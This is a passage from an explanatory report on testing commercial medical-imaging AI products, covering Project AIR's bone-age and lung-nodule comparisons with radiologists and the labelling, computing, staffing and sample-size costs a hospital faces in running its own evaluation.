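Both bone-age products did about as well as human readers. On 326 children, their root mean square errors were 0.57 and 0.63 years, compared with 0.68 years for the readers, who each saw a random subset of 95 X-rays. For lung nodules, the researchers used 386 patients and took the correct answers from CT scans, which show nodules that a reader may miss on an X-ray. The readers had an average AUC of 0.81. Four of the seven products did better, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.93. The other three did not differ measurably from the readers, though the study may have missed a real difference.

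Eight eligible products are missing from these results. Diagnostic Imaging reported that several vendors declined to take part. A vendor that suspects its product is weak has more reason to decline, so the nine tested products are probably better than the market as a whole. Hospitals could counter this by requiring an independent test before they buy a product.

Project AIR's patients all came from Dutch hospitals, so the results provide little evidence of how the products would perform on patients elsewhere. The method would transfer more easily, because hospitals in another country could invite the same vendors to submit the same versions, run them on local patients and compare the results with the Dutch ones. In September 2024 the project invited vendors to submit new products and updated versions for a second round on lung nodules, as Besouw (2024) announced in *Lung nodule detection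 on X-ray*.

Even a test of the product itself may not match how doctors use it. Project AIR scored each product alone, but most such products are meant to support a doctor, who can overrule them. BoneXpert's developers first intended it to replace the radiologist's reading. *Comparison of bone age assessment using manual Greulich and Pyle method*, a study of South African children, reports that most radiologists in a 2020 and 2021 survey of 149 European departments used it as an aid. Products do sometimes enter contests. The same study reports that BoneXpert came fourth in RSNA's 2017 bone-age contest, nine years after it went on sale.

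### What a test costs a poorly resourced hospital

Labelling is likely to be the largest expense. If two radiologists each spent five minutes on every image, 400 X-rays would take a combined 67 hours. Outlining tumours takes far longer per patient. Using one reader would halve the time, but the hospital couldn't tell how reliable the labels were. The MIDRC contest needed 3,801 readings to label each of its validation and test cases three times, and agreement between the sets of readings was only moderate to good (kappa 0.68 to 0.74). The contest relied on 22 volunteers, one of whom labelled 1,163 cases, and a hospital with two radiologists can't count on that much help.

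Medical records can supply some labels more cheaply. *Comparison of three commercial AI tools for detection and malignancy assessment*, from June 2026, classified lung nodules as cancerous or harmless using laboratory results or at least two years of follow-up scans. In a hospital where many patients cannot afford to come back, this method would leave out the poorest, for whom a model might work differently.

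*Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets* mentions adding synthetic images when a disease is too rare to provide enough real ones. Synthetic images cost little, but a good score on them would be weak evidence that a model works on real patients.

Testing a model takes relatively little computing. Running all 41 FeTS models on images from 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor, or about two hours per model. A hospital without a suitable processor could borrow one for a day, provided the patients' images stay under its control. If a product runs only on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives the test images and could later train on them. The hospital would need a contract that forbids this, or new images for the next test.

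Staff may be harder to find than equipment. Meine and colleagues note that running someone else's algorithm still takes an expert who can work out undocumented assumptions about file formats and settings. In FeTS, the organisers gave remote support for weeks, but a hospital testing alone would not have this help. Even in the Netherlands, radiology departments named cost and IT difficulties as the main obstacles to using AI in a survey reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Which radiology AI tools are the Dutch using clinically?*. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* quotes the Project AIR researchers as saying that hospitals seldom have the staff or money to compare products before buying.

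A test set also goes out of date as the hospital replaces scanners and its patients change. Replacing 100 of 400 cases each year would renew the whole set in four years and take about 17 hours of labelling a year at the rate assumed above. When the vendor updates the product, the hospital can run both versions on the same old cases to see whether the update made it better or worse. It can run the current version on the new cases to see whether changes in its patients have affected the product's performance.

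A year's 100 new cases would reveal only a large fall in performance. If 30 of the patients had the disease and the model detected it in 27, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity would be 74% to 97%. Ten hospitals that each labelled 100 cases a year by the same rules would together have about 300 patients with the disease, and they could share one technician and one contract with the vendor. MedPerf would let them combine their scores without exchanging scans. Zenk and colleagues warn that changes in staff, hardware and software make such a network hard to maintain, so it would need steady funding.
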